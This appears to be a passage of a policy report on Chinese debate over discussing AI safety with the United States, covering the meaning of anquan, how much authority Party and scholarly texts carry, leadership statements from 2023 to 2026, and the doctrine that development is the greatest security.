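# The debate in China over discussing AI safety with the United States

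## Background: who speaks in this debate and what "AI safety" means in Chinese

The United States and China build the world's most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each government regards AI as critical to its rivalry with the other. Chinese scholars, officials and commentators disagree about whether the two countries should discuss the dangers of AI despite this rivalry. Supporters argue that the worst accidents would cross borders. Some sceptics believe that American talk of AI safety serves to keep China behind, some put economic growth first, and some want the United Nations to write the rules.

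The two governments' official contacts on AI, up to early December 2026, took place in:

- Geneva, May 2024
- Lima, November 2024
- Beijing, May 2026
- Washington, September 2026
- Shenzhen, November 2026

Official talks, or Track 1, are meetings between the two governments. In a Track II dialogue, scholars, former officials and company experts meet without speaking for their governments. Track 1.5 adds serving officials who attend in a private capacity. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes using Track II for the less sensitive subjects and leaving the rest to the governments. Track II stayed fairly active while official talks stalled after Geneva, according to *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a Geopolitechs newsletter article by someone who has taken part in such meetings.

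In this report, "frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. "Loss of control" means an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. "Chip controls" are the American export restrictions on advanced AI chips, the equipment for making them, and remote access to computing power.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". Wiktionary's entry *安全* lists "safety comes first" and "security check" among its everyday uses. English is one of the few languages to separate the two ideas, according to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025).

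The difference between safety and security matters to engineers. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "this anquan is not that anquan"), explains it to Chinese computer scientists by the direction of harm. Safety concerns the harm a system may do to the people and things around it, through a fault, a design flaw or foreseeable misuse, while security concerns the harm that attackers, insiders or a tampered supply chain may do to the system. Zhao, who works at Wuhan University, gives the example of an attacker who bypasses a self-driving car's check on software updates and changes a threshold in its perception software. This is a security failure, but it also invalidates the argument that the car is safe. Reviewers whose paperwork describes everything as an "anquan problem" may check the list of road hazards without asking who might attack the car.

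Zhao adds that Chinese researchers understand the difference between safety and security but lack an easy way to mark it, so each writer has to convey it through context. Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao* (安保), a word familiar from the protection of people and premises, for security. The proposal would not change existing laws, which use *anquan* for security, as in the Chinese titles of the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law.

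In politics the ambiguity is harder to clear up, because some speakers have no wish to. Senior Chinese leaders have for years used a phrase, 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控, that has two correct English translations:

- Ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable.
- Ensure that AI is secure, reliable and controllable.

"Safe" suggests engineers who test a system for dangerous faults and make sure they can switch it off, while "secure" suggests a state that protects its technology from foreign interference and keeps it under national control. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, Sheehan (2024) judged from the context that leaders had mainly meant national security and sovereign control. Where the context is unclear, he writes "safety/security".

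Chinese regulators also use *anquan* to mean the political acceptability of what a chatbot produces. In December 2024 Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei signed a pledge on *anquan*, which the English version translated as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw in the pledge a surprising consensus with foreign developers on catastrophic risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes this, citing standards released in March 2025 by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator. The standards require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it at least monthly and guard against 31 risks. The first risks listed are violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the pledge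 contributed to the standards.

That overlap is good evidence of what the companies must do to launch a product in China, but weaker evidence of what they meant by the pledge, since a company can censor its chatbot and also worry about losing control of it. The Party also doesn't always use *anquan* to mean censorship. In July 2024, its Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*. The clause appeared among provisions on disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biological hazards, while a separate section dealt with AI-generated content. Sheehan infers from this context that the drafters had large-scale threats to the public in mind.

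An American and a Chinese delegate can therefore both endorse "cooperation on AI anquan" in good faith and arrive with different agendas. Geopolitechs gives a first-hand account of Track II meetings where Chinese participants mostly raised American chip restrictions, the registration of models with regulators, content rules and copyright, while the Americans wanted to discuss catastrophic risks and loss of control over future systems. A vague phrase probably makes such a meeting easier to arrange but leads to an argument later about its purpose.

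### Who speaks, and with how much authority

The Communist Party conducts most of its policy arguments out of public view. *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang, 2025), a study for the American research institute RAND, describes an internal system of restricted documents (*neibu*) in which officials and advisers may disagree. Open publications (*gongkai*) present the outcome of these arguments. The weight of a Chinese text therefore depends on who approved it, not on how forceful its language is.

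Collective Party documents rank highest: the reports of Party congresses, the five-year plans and the decisions of Central Committee meetings. A congress report goes through about a year of drafting and several thousand suggested revisions. Speeches by Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary and China's president, also bind officials, and the Party checks lower-level rules against them. Below Xi are the other six members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the most powerful people in the country after him. One of them, Ding Xuexiang, is China's top science and technology official, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. A text at this level shows that the leadership has settled on a position and expects officials to follow it, but it is often little evidence of what they will do. The Central Committee's July 2024 decision, for example,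 did not name the risks it covered or the body that would supervise them.

Counting words is a poor way to read these documents. Several analysts concluded that security had gained on other priorities because *anquan* appeared 91 times in the 2022 congress report, up from 54 in the previous one. Wang rejects this method and looks instead at whether officials and newspapers across the system repeat a new formula word for word, a practice known as *biaotai*, or declaring one's position. Widespread repetition shows that the leadership backs the formula, but not that each official who repeats it believes it.

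The State Council, China's cabinet, and the ministries turn Party decisions into rules. A binding regulation is the best evidence of what the state requires. A readout, the government's own summary of a meeting, is good evidence of what the government wants people to know about it. Ministries also issue non-binding texts, which are easy to overrate. In 2021 an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms saying that AI should always remain under human control. Sheehan took this as a first hint that such concerns had entered policy discussion, but noted that one ministry's non-binding text does not necessarily represent the leadership. Xi adopted similar language two years later, in China's Global AI Governance Initiative, but nobody could have known from the ministry's text that he would.

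Technical standards bodies work one level further down. One of them, the committee known as TC260, publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, a plan for future standards. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in the framework's second version over the abuse of open-source models and over loss of control. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Sheehan recounts asking people involved how much this reflected government thinking. They told him that the subject was on the agenda but that nobody had yet decided what to think about it.

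Newspaper articles also differ in authority. In the *People's Daily*, the Party's main paper, unsigned editorials carry the most authority, followed by articles by "commentator". Both express views that the Central Committee has approved. Some pen names also represent an institution; "Zhong Sheng", for instance, marks the paper's line on international affairs. In Wang's scheme, an article under a real person's name is only semi-authoritative, even when the person is senior. It gives one influential view, probably among several. This matters for AI because signed articles tend to be more explicit. After the July 2024 decision, an official from Jiangsu province wrote in the *People's Daily* that China needed research on "frontier safety technology". The official explanation of the decision, which had more authority, covered jobs, privacy and international norms.

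State think tanks advise the bodies that own or sponsor them. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is an affiliate of the Ministry of State Security, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology works under the industry ministry. Their papers show which problems and remedies officials are likely hearing about, but not whether anyone has accepted the advice. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects essays from CICIR and from scholars at Tsinghua and Fudan universities. It warns that the essays are not government policy, though they help shape the debate.

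University scholars matter more in China than an American reader might expect. They fill the government's advisory bodies, and Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, describe academics as main conduits for policy ideas. Four people recur in this debate:

- Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads a centre for international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing.
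- Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, studies technology policy and advises the State Council.
- Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in the field.
- Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks.

All four have connections to the state, and university presidents are generally Party officials. Even so, an essay or a signature on an open letter proves only that the writer or signer holds a view and could publish it. Company executives have less of a public voice than their American counterparts and are less interested in having one. Their pledges are evidence of what a firm has promised, but not of what it tests.

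Tabloids and online commentators carry the least authority. According to 88 Bar's *Decoding the ‘voice of China’ through media reports*, Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst who specialized in assessing Chinese sources, considers nothing in the nationalist *Global Times* authoritative, because the paper is a commercial venture that does not represent its parent, the *People's Daily*. Foreign reporters still often quote it as the voice of China. 88 Bar also describes Zhong Sheng's articles as more temperate than those signed by outside scholars. A tabloid column or popular post can show that an argument is circulating and that the censors have let it stand, but not how many people share it or whether any official does.

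In *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Arcesati and Creemers compare four texts of different rank. A State Council readout and a vice minister's remarks focused on growth and productivity. A white paper from the industry ministry's think tank weighed uses against risks. In an academic journal, Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong argued that leadership in AI had become a tool of American hegemony. The journal article alone would give the impression that Beijing is preoccupied with the United States, but its argument had, by Arcesati's account, grown more common since the chip controls began, and someone who read only the readout would miss it.

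The documents that best establish policy show the least disagreement, because officials settle their differences before publication. Open argument takes place mainly among think tanks, scholars and commentators, whose statements bind no one. Readers who rely only on official readouts and the *People's Daily* will miss this range of views. ChinaTalk's *How to Grok the CCP* records the same complaint about foreign research on China generally. An analyst at Brookings, an American think tank, writes that Chinese media are no "flourishing laboratory of independent ideas", but also finds it hard to believe that everyone in China agrees on a charged political question.

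### Texts for foreigners and texts for Chinese readers

A text's language is another clue to its purpose. The English-language editions of Chinese newspapers are for foreign readers, and an official or scholar who writes in them usually wants to influence opinion abroad. These articles can show what Beijing would like other governments to hear. Texts in Chinese are better evidence of a debate among Chinese people, although their authors may be writing to please superiors.

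In February 2025 a network of Chinese institutions launched a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), but its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, puts development before *anquan* and describes a research network. An English-language opinion article presented it to foreigners as China's version of an AI safety institute, but Singer and colleagues found few signs that it would test models or take on other domestic duties, as the British and American institutes do.

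Official translations can also soften a text. The Party's own English version of the July 2024 decision uses the phrase "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates the same clause more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The official version omits the word "regulation", which a Chinese company would have good reason to care about.

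## What the Party leadership has said about AI safety since 2023

In 2023, Chinese leaders were already telling foreign audiences that people must keep control of AI, an idea included in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative that October. In January 2024, Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranked official, called human control over AI a red line at the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* review of that year. Since then the leadership has also written AI safety into its instructions to Chinese officials, and in July 2026 Xi spoke publicly about preventing "loss of control".

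### From the Third Plenum to Shenzhen

The Central Committee adopted its July 2024 decision at the Third Plenum, the third full meeting of its five-year term, which ended on 18 July. Third Plenums have traditionally dealt with the economy, and this one produced 300 reform measures due by 2029, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*. The clause on AI oversight (建立人工智能安全监管制度) is half a sentence in Article 51 of 60, after a promise to strengthen cybersecurity. Unlike Xi's 2023 initiative, which offered principles to all countries, the clause directed Chinese officials to set up an oversight system. China Media Project (2024) concluded that AI safety had moved rapidly up the Party's agenda.

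At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared safety to a car's brakes, saying that a driver who can't rely on them can't press the accelerator with confidence. He was presenting safety as a condition of rapid development rather than an obstacle to it.

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, a body of 24 senior officials, held a study session on AI, its first since October 2018. At these sessions an outside expert lectures and Xi then gives a speech, which the public sees only in summary. The lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University. According to the state news agency's summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" alongside an unprecedented opportunity, and called for systems of "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response".

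Those three tasks were new. The Third Plenum had called for oversight without describing it, while Xi described a system like those governments maintain for floods and epidemics. He did not say what it should detect. Most of the summary concerns chips, software, data, talent and government support for industry.

Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's largest AI event, on 26 July 2025. AFP's *China says balance between AI development, security 'urgently requires consensus'* (2025) quotes him as saying that "how to find a balance between development and security urgently requires further consensus". He also said that humanity should always control AI. Geopolitechs (2025) summarised his three proposals as concerning access to AI, joint innovation and joint governance. His main announcement was a plan for the international body that became WAICO.

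Li added little on safety itself. Concordia AI, which had staff in the hall, judged in its *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) that his message was very similar to the one he gave at the 2024 conference, although he went into more depth than the official summary shows. The conference also issued an action plan with more detailed ideas, including shared platforms for safety testing and a global framework for exchanging information about threats. But the plan was issued in the conference's name, not the central government's, and it named no agency to carry it out.

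In March 2026 the national legislature approved the 15th five-year plan, which runs to 2030. The draft submitted to legislators mentioned AI 52 times, compared with 11 in the previous plan, according to *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility*, a South China Morning Post report published in The Star. It called for a "full life-cycle risk management system for AI", with safety monitoring and emergency response, and for a clearer division of responsibility among developers, operators and users. This went further than earlier texts by covering a system's development as well as its use. Under the draft, the government would also use AI for public security, to improve its own "perception and early warning". Officials could therefore describe protecting people from AI in much the same terms as using AI to police them.

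Xi attended the Shanghai conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026, according to *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026), a report for the German broadcaster DW. The government published his full speech in Chinese and English as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026). He made four points, on innovation, safety, cultural diversity and global governance. On safety, he asked countries to prevent "abuses and malicious use" and to keep AI "always under human control". Near the end of the speech, he called on them to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (防范失控).

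This was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank. Writing in DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, she also noted that Xi distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones (内生和衍生风险), which may mean he was referring to flaws in the models themselves as well as the consequences of using them.

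The Chinese and English versions of the speech differ in two relevant places. In the Chinese version, the faster the technology advances, the more promptly people must improve the measures against losing control of it. The English version weakens this link between the pace of the technology and the pace of safeguards. Elsewhere, the Chinese gives development and *anquan* equal weight (发展和安全并重), while the English has China laying "great emphasis on safety and security", which foreign readers would take as a commitment to safety rather than a balance between two goals.

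Officials also did not emphasize the new phrase. A same-day summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), includes the line about human control but omits the sentence on loss of control. The ministry may have cut that sentence only for length, since it also cut almost everything around it.

When Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said that China and the United States should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Global Times (2026), citing Xinhua. Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) reports the same message. At their meeting a year earlier, Xi had spoken only of "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and other fields, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. He had urged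 all countries in July to keep AI under human control, and in Shenzhen he presented this as a joint task for the two governments.

The table lists these texts in descending order of authority. For the five-year plan it relies on the draft as The Star described it.

| Text | Authority | Risk named | Space for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | Central Committee | None; its place among public-security measures implies social stability | Half a sentence in one of 60 articles |
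| Five-year plan, March 2026 | Party leadership and legislature | None | Several provisions |
| Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 | Xi, full text | Misuse and loss of control | One of four points, plus two later passages |
| Politburo session, April 2025 | Xi, official summary | "Unprecedented" risks, not specified | One of six paragraphs on his speech |
| Xi to Trump, November 2026 | Xi, official summary | Loss of control, implied by "human control" | One sentence |
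| Li Qiang in Shanghai, July 2025 | Premier, official summary | Loss of control, implied by "human control" | A few remarks |
| Ding Xuexiang at Davos, January 2025 | Vice premier | None | One comparison |

None of these texts describes AI as a danger to social stability, although foreign analysts often assume that this is the Party's main concern. The evidence for that assumption is where the clause appears in the Third Plenum decision and the content rules that regulators enforce.

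### How a phrase reaches the ministries

A clause in a Central Committee decision obliges officials to work out which part of it they are responsible for. It is not a law that companies can break. Article 57 of the Third Plenum decision requires Party committees at every level to carry out the Central Committee's plans in their own regions and departments. Article 60 requires departments to set tasks and timelines, and a designated department to take charge of each reform. The leadership then inspects progress on the major reforms.

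The Party group that leads the legislature's standing committee met on 19 July 2024, the day after the plenum, to study the decision. The group called it a "programmatic document" and told the legislature's staff to take "solid steps" on the tasks that fell to them, according to NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024).

Lower-level officials need to know what a phrase means before they can act on it, so Party publishers produce study guides. One of them, *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, comes from publishing houses under the Party's propaganda and organization departments. Its entry on supply chains quotes the relevant clause, gives the approved reasons why the subject has become urgent, and lists the tasks.

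Agencies then link projects to the phrase. On 9 September 2024, less than eight weeks after the plenum, the Cyberspace Administration of China arranged for TC260 to release the first AI Safety Governance Framework. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives this date and describes the framework's annual updates as a way for the regulator to keep its influence over AI policy. China Media Project suggested that the release might explain what the plenum's clause meant.

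The committee had probably begun work before the plenum, since eight weeks is a short time to write such a document. If so, the clause gave an existing project a mandate from the Party leadership. This is common in bureaucracies, and it makes cause and effect hard to establish from dates alone. An agency that wants a larger role in AI has good reason to present work already under way as carrying out the Central Committee's instructions.

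The phrase, or something close to it, later entered Chinese law. The Third Plenum had mentioned AI safety and cybersecurity in the same sentence, and in late 2025 the legislature added a clause on AI to the revised Cybersecurity Law, according to Concordia AI's newsletter. The same issue covered a standard for emergency response to AI incidents, one of the three tasks Xi had set out in April.

Later texts repeat Xi's list of tasks more than the Third Plenum clause. The draft five-year plan includes monitoring and emergency response, and Xi's Shanghai speech repeats all three tasks almost word for word. By Wang's test of repetition, the list is better evidence than the clause that the leadership has settled on a formula. The formula describes what officials should build but doesn't specify which dangers it is meant to address.

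More than two years after the plenum, the oversight system is still piecemeal. TC260 published a third version of its framework in September 2026, and in October Concordia AI was covering experts' drafts of an AI law. The work is not late by the Party's own timetable, which sets a deadline of 2029.

### How far concern has risen

Some analysts think these texts suggest that the leadership worries more about severe risks than it used to. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, recalls that safety usually came at the bottom of leaders' remarks or in a brief list with other subjects. In July 2026 Xi placed it second of four, and a few days earlier he had given it more attention than usual at a national science and technology conference. The language has also become more specific, moving from unexplained "safety" in 2024 to emergency response in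 2025 and loss of control in 2026. Paul Triolo heard a leading AI safety researcher joke that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me" (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026).

This evidence is limited because leaders have talked about human control of AI mostly to foreigners: at Davos, at an international conference in Shanghai and to an American president. The documents that instruct Chinese officials are vaguer. The Third Plenum decision names no severe risk, and neither does the draft plan, as The Star describes it.

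A Politburo session on future industries, held on 30 January 2026, shows the same gap. Arcesati writes that Xi had already warned of loss of control there, in a discussion of future technologies in general. The official summary, available in translation as CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), contains no such warning. On risk, it includes only an instruction to officials to balance development and security and "guard against related risks". Xi may well have said more at the session, but officials would not have learned it from the summary.

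Lu suggests that China's leaders speak differently abroad because they now gain from showing foreign customers and governments that they share their worries. While Chinese models lagged behind, decision-makers could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem, but those models are now approaching the frontier. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic, and whether action will follow.

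I would not explain the whole change this way, though.

 

Arcesati points out that Xi's speech in Shanghai was meant for China as well as the world, and Chinese officials study his speeches closely. On 10 September 2026, less than two months after the speech, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control and biological risks, which would not have been necessary if the concern were only for show to foreigners.

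Other readers of the same texts see safety as a minor part of documents about growth. The table supports this reading by showing how little space safety receives, and so do the leadership's numerical targets. The AI Plus initiative, which the five-year plan makes a top priority, aims to integrate AI into 90 per cent of China's economy by 2030. In Shanghai, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. He set no comparable target for safety, such as a number of models to test or a date by which testing must begin.

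The space a Party document gives AI safety is an unreliable measure of the leadership's concern. Third Plenums and five-year plans are mainly meant to cover economic policy, so they would give AI safety little room even if the leadership were alarmed. Half a sentence in 2024 was enough to give regulators a mandate. Word counts are also unreliable. *Anquan* occurs nine times in the Chinese text of Xi's Shanghai speech, but three of those are in a single sentence against "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others. That sentence is a complaint about other governments' conduct, probably including American chip controls, rather than about dangerous AI.

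A more serious objection to the optimistic reading is that officials' use of "control" is ambiguous. Arcesati notes that in Chinese AI policy the word can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The day before Xi's speech, the Party's main theory journal published an essay that, in her reading, stretched human control to include preserving human judgment and power. She thinks it is unclear whether the leaders share the international safety community's worry about systems whose goals differ from their makers'.

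Alvin Wang Graylin, who also attended the 2026 conference, heard something similar from people close to the regulators, who told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. He found loss of control largely absent from the priorities of Chinese AI companies, though some safety institutes were paying it more attention. Graylin and colleagues therefore expect proposals about it to gain little support. His account rests on private conversations in July, before the regulator's warning in September, so it may understate the regulator's interest. Still, it is better evidence of what companies were doing that summer than a speech would be.

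The optimists are therefore right about the direction of change, but growth still ranks higher, as the sceptics say. The duties that companies face are consistent with both views. China has binding rules on registration and content, but Lu describes its requirements for the underlying models as modest. Companies have mainly addressed severe risks through promises. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the pledge that 17 of them signed in December 2024 closely resembles the one that developers from around the world made at a summit in Seoul. The article also found that DeepSeek was missing from a second round in July 2025.

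The Third Plenum clause, the Politburo summary and Xi's Shanghai speech contain no funding figures for AI safety. Texts at this level normally don't, because ministries and science agencies set budgets later, so the omission is only weak evidence that the leadership is indifferent.

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects Xi's speech to lead to more pre-release testing of models' capabilities and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release. Compulsory tests for loss of control, as distinct from tests for banned content, would be much stronger evidence of concern than another speech.

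## The doctrine that development is the greatest security

Chinese scholars and executives who put growth ahead of AI safety can cite a Party formula, 发展是最大的安全, which means "development is the greatest security". Its negative form, 不发展是最大的不安全, means "failing to develop is the greatest insecurity". In 2024, Sheehan described the negative form as a long-standing Party phrase that scholars and advisers often invoked when discussing AI policy.

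### From Asian security to AI

Xi used slightly different wording on 21 May 2014, at a summit on Asian security in Shanghai. The Chinese text of his speech reads 对亚洲大多数国家来说，发展就是最大安全. The official translation, *New Asian Security Concept For New Progress in Security Cooperation* (Xi, 2014), renders this as "development means the greatest security" for "most Asian countries".

Xi was talking about poverty and war. He said that the tree of peace does not grow on barren land, and he urged governments to improve people's lives and narrow the gap between rich and poor. The speech doesn't mention AI. It also doesn't clearly rank development above security. Shortly before saying that development is the greatest security, Xi called development the foundation of security and security the precondition for development.

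Other parts of the speech favour dialogue. Xi advised countries to start security cooperation with less sensitive subjects, and he objected to any country seeking "absolute security" at the expense of others. His 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative drew on the speech's conciliatory side. It repeats the description of security as common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable, and the principle that development and security deserve equal weight, but it omits the line that development is the greatest security. Zhang Dongdong's *三大全球倡议与人工智能全球治理的新理路* (2024; roughly, "three global initiatives and a new approach to global AI governance") also applies the four-part description to AI and contrasts it with a Western pursuit of absolute security.

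Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, may have been the first person to apply the formula to AI. In March 2023 Elon Musk and a group of AI experts published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Zhou replied on 30 March that "the greatest risk to security is the lack of development", according to Global Times' *AI development 'should not stop', as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023). He expected the technology to start an industrial revolution and make countries more competitive. He wrote on the social media platform Weibo that Chinese companies were about two years behind GPT-4, so it was too early to worry about the risks, according to Liu's *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks* (2023). Zhou also had a commercial interest, since 360 was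 building its own model.

Xi used "development" to mean rising incomes in poor countries, while Zhou used it much more narrowly to mean building large language models. A country might raise incomes by using existing AI widely, without racing to build the most powerful systems, so Xi's authority does not necessarily support Zhou's conclusion.

### The argument and its gap

Applied to AI, the doctrine rests on an argument that different writers supply in parts:

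1. A country that falls behind in AI exposes itself to coercion.
2. Coercion by a stronger rival is the gravest threat it faces.
3. Slowing AI development therefore increases total danger, even if it prevents some accidents.

In *A Reshaped World?*, Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong support the claim about weakness by arguing that leadership in AI will shape the distribution of power among countries, and that the leaders will have more say over technical standards, faster productivity growth and more control over information. In his commentary with Arcesati on this and other Chinese texts, Creemers concludes that China must catch up to protect its autonomy or face Western hegemony again. American chip controls make the danger of coercion easy to believe.

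The claim that coercion is the gravest threat gets less support. In the opinion article *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权* (roughly, "how to keep a firm grip on the initiative in AI governance"), Zhang Xin lists loss of control among AI's risks, along with bias, deepfakes and job losses. Zhang adds that technology blockades by certain Western countries have made AI's *anquan* risks worse. This puts coercion and accidents in the same category but doesn't show which is the greater threat. The word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", makes ranking coercion above accidents seem more natural than it is. In English, someone would have to argue that losing security to a rival is worse than having an unsafe machine, and a listener would probably ask how much worse.

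Even if coercion is a greater threat than accidents, slowing down could reduce the total danger, depending on how much a particular delay changes each threat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that coercion accounts for 80 units of danger and accidents for 20. If a three-month delay for testing added one unit to the first and removed five from the second, total danger would fall from 100 to 96, although coercion would still be by far the larger part. A defender of the doctrine needs to show that delays increase the danger from coercion more than they reduce the danger from accidents, which the slogan alone does not establish.

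The argument has an American counterpart. In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S*, Tse describes a belief in Washington that China neglects safety and that racing ahead is therefore the safer long-term choice for the United States. Each country then has a reason to speed up when the other does. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University calls this a paradox in which the harder each side seeks security through technological advantage, the more insecurity both may create.

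### What each version means for talks

Taken literally, Zhou's sentence means that growth outranks safety, though not everyone who speaks of development and security together means this. Jin Xianmin, a quantum communication researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, opposed the 2023 letter just as firmly, arguing that human civilisation should be able to move forward. On this view, there is a presumption against any safety rule that slows development.

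A milder version of the doctrine is that growth comes first and rules follow. Zhou's remark that it was "too early" to worry fits this version better than his slogan does. Li (2025) reports in *Governance, tech key to healthy AI* that Wu Dong, chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration of China, said in November 2025 that China would continue to prioritise AI development through 2030. His agency already regulates AI, so he is unlikely to have meant that all rules should wait.

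"Growth first" should apply only for a limited time. Zhou's two years ended in March 2025, and that September Yao Xu of Fudan University wrote that models such as DeepSeek showed China leading in some areas (Yao, *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, 2025). By Zhou's reasoning, it is no longer too early to worry about systems like GPT-4. But anyone who restarts the two-year count with every new American model will never reach the stage of making rules.

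Much recent policy writing instead presents growth and safety as supporting each other. In *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (roughly, "blue book on AI safety governance"), the industry ministry's think tank argued in January 2026 that industry can develop sustainably only with a "safety core" (安全内核) inside its "development flywheel" (发展飞轮). Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe safety and development as a "dialectical unity", meaning that each depends on the other, in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (roughly, "an AI law: necessity and feasibility"), from a symposium on a future AI law. Yao Xu prefers the phrase "two hands, both strong" and wants developers to consider security from the earliest stages of research.

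These phrases do not specify how much safety work is enough. Zhang Yaqin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the technology company Baidu, wants companies to "simultaneously develop and govern" and to spend 10 per cent of their funds on studying risk, according to Yicai's *10% of AI Budget Should Be Earmarked for Risk, Tsinghua Professor Says*. In October 2023, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan had already joined foreign scientists in asking major companies to set aside one-third of their AI research budgets for safety. Both figures are consistent with the idea that growth and safety go together, but a much smaller figure might be too.

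The differences between these versions matter in practice when the two governments discuss thresholds, incident reports or a slowdown. A threshold here means a level of dangerous capability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. The table lists the likely consequences of each version, which are inferences, not positions its holders have announced.

| Version | Thresholds | Incident reports | Slowdown |
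|---|---|---|---|
| Growth outranks safety | Reject any that could delay a Chinese model | Accept only if they cost little and expose no weakness | Reject |
| Growth comes first and rules follow | Postpone until China has caught up | Could start now, because they need not delay development | Reject while China is behind |
| Growth and safety support each other | Accept if both countries help write them | Accept on equal terms | Possible for a model that fails its tests, but hard to justify for the whole industry |

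Incident reporting is therefore the easiest of the three to reconcile with the doctrine. A slowdown is the hardest, even for people who take safety seriously, because the language of mutual support leaves unclear which goal should take priority when a test fails shortly before a planned release.

### A known rival and an unknown accident

Chinese officials can read American export rules and count the chips that companies fail to obtain, but nobody can reliably predict a loss-of-control accident, and officials have no comparable record of past ones. The American threat therefore easily seems larger. The doctrine does not specify when the risk of an accident should matter more, and it applies equally to a customer-service chatbot and to a system that can improve itself beyond its makers' control.

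In that second case, development could be the main source of insecurity. Gao Wen, who directs a major Chinese AI laboratory and lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018, warned in a 2021 paper with his co-authors that if AI came to far surpass human abilities by improving itself, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic" without sufficient countermeasures. Yet at the 2024 Shanghai conference, Gao described such general intelligence as a distant possibility, while Andrew Yao wanted an urgent shift of research towards safety. Part of the disagreement is therefore about timing, and someone can accept the danger while still putting growth first for now.

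One way to handle the uncertainty is to plan for the worst case without estimating its probability. Weng (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (roughly, "from second-order control to fourth-order avoidance"), proposes designing AI rules with a "Chernobyl accident" in mind, including safety thresholds, worst-case planning and fault-tolerant backup systems. Weng, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, the Party's academy for officials, justifies this by "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), another Party phrase. Writers can evidently use Party language to defend approaches to AI other than the doctrine of development.

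Zeng Yi challenges the doctrine more directly. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he told a *People's Daily* commentator why safety should be the top priority in any attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The interview, headlined "Better slow than sorry", appeared in English with a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's own. It is therefore weak evidence of a change in policy, but it shows that a prominent Chinese scientist can publicly put safety first.

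A defender of the doctrine could answer that fear of an unknown accident could justify any delay. This is a fair objection to vague warnings, but it weakens as evidence accumulates. In September 2026, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua wrote in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (roughly, "China and the US should jointly advance AI safety") that accidents involving frontier systems were becoming more common.

### Whether rules would lock in the American lead

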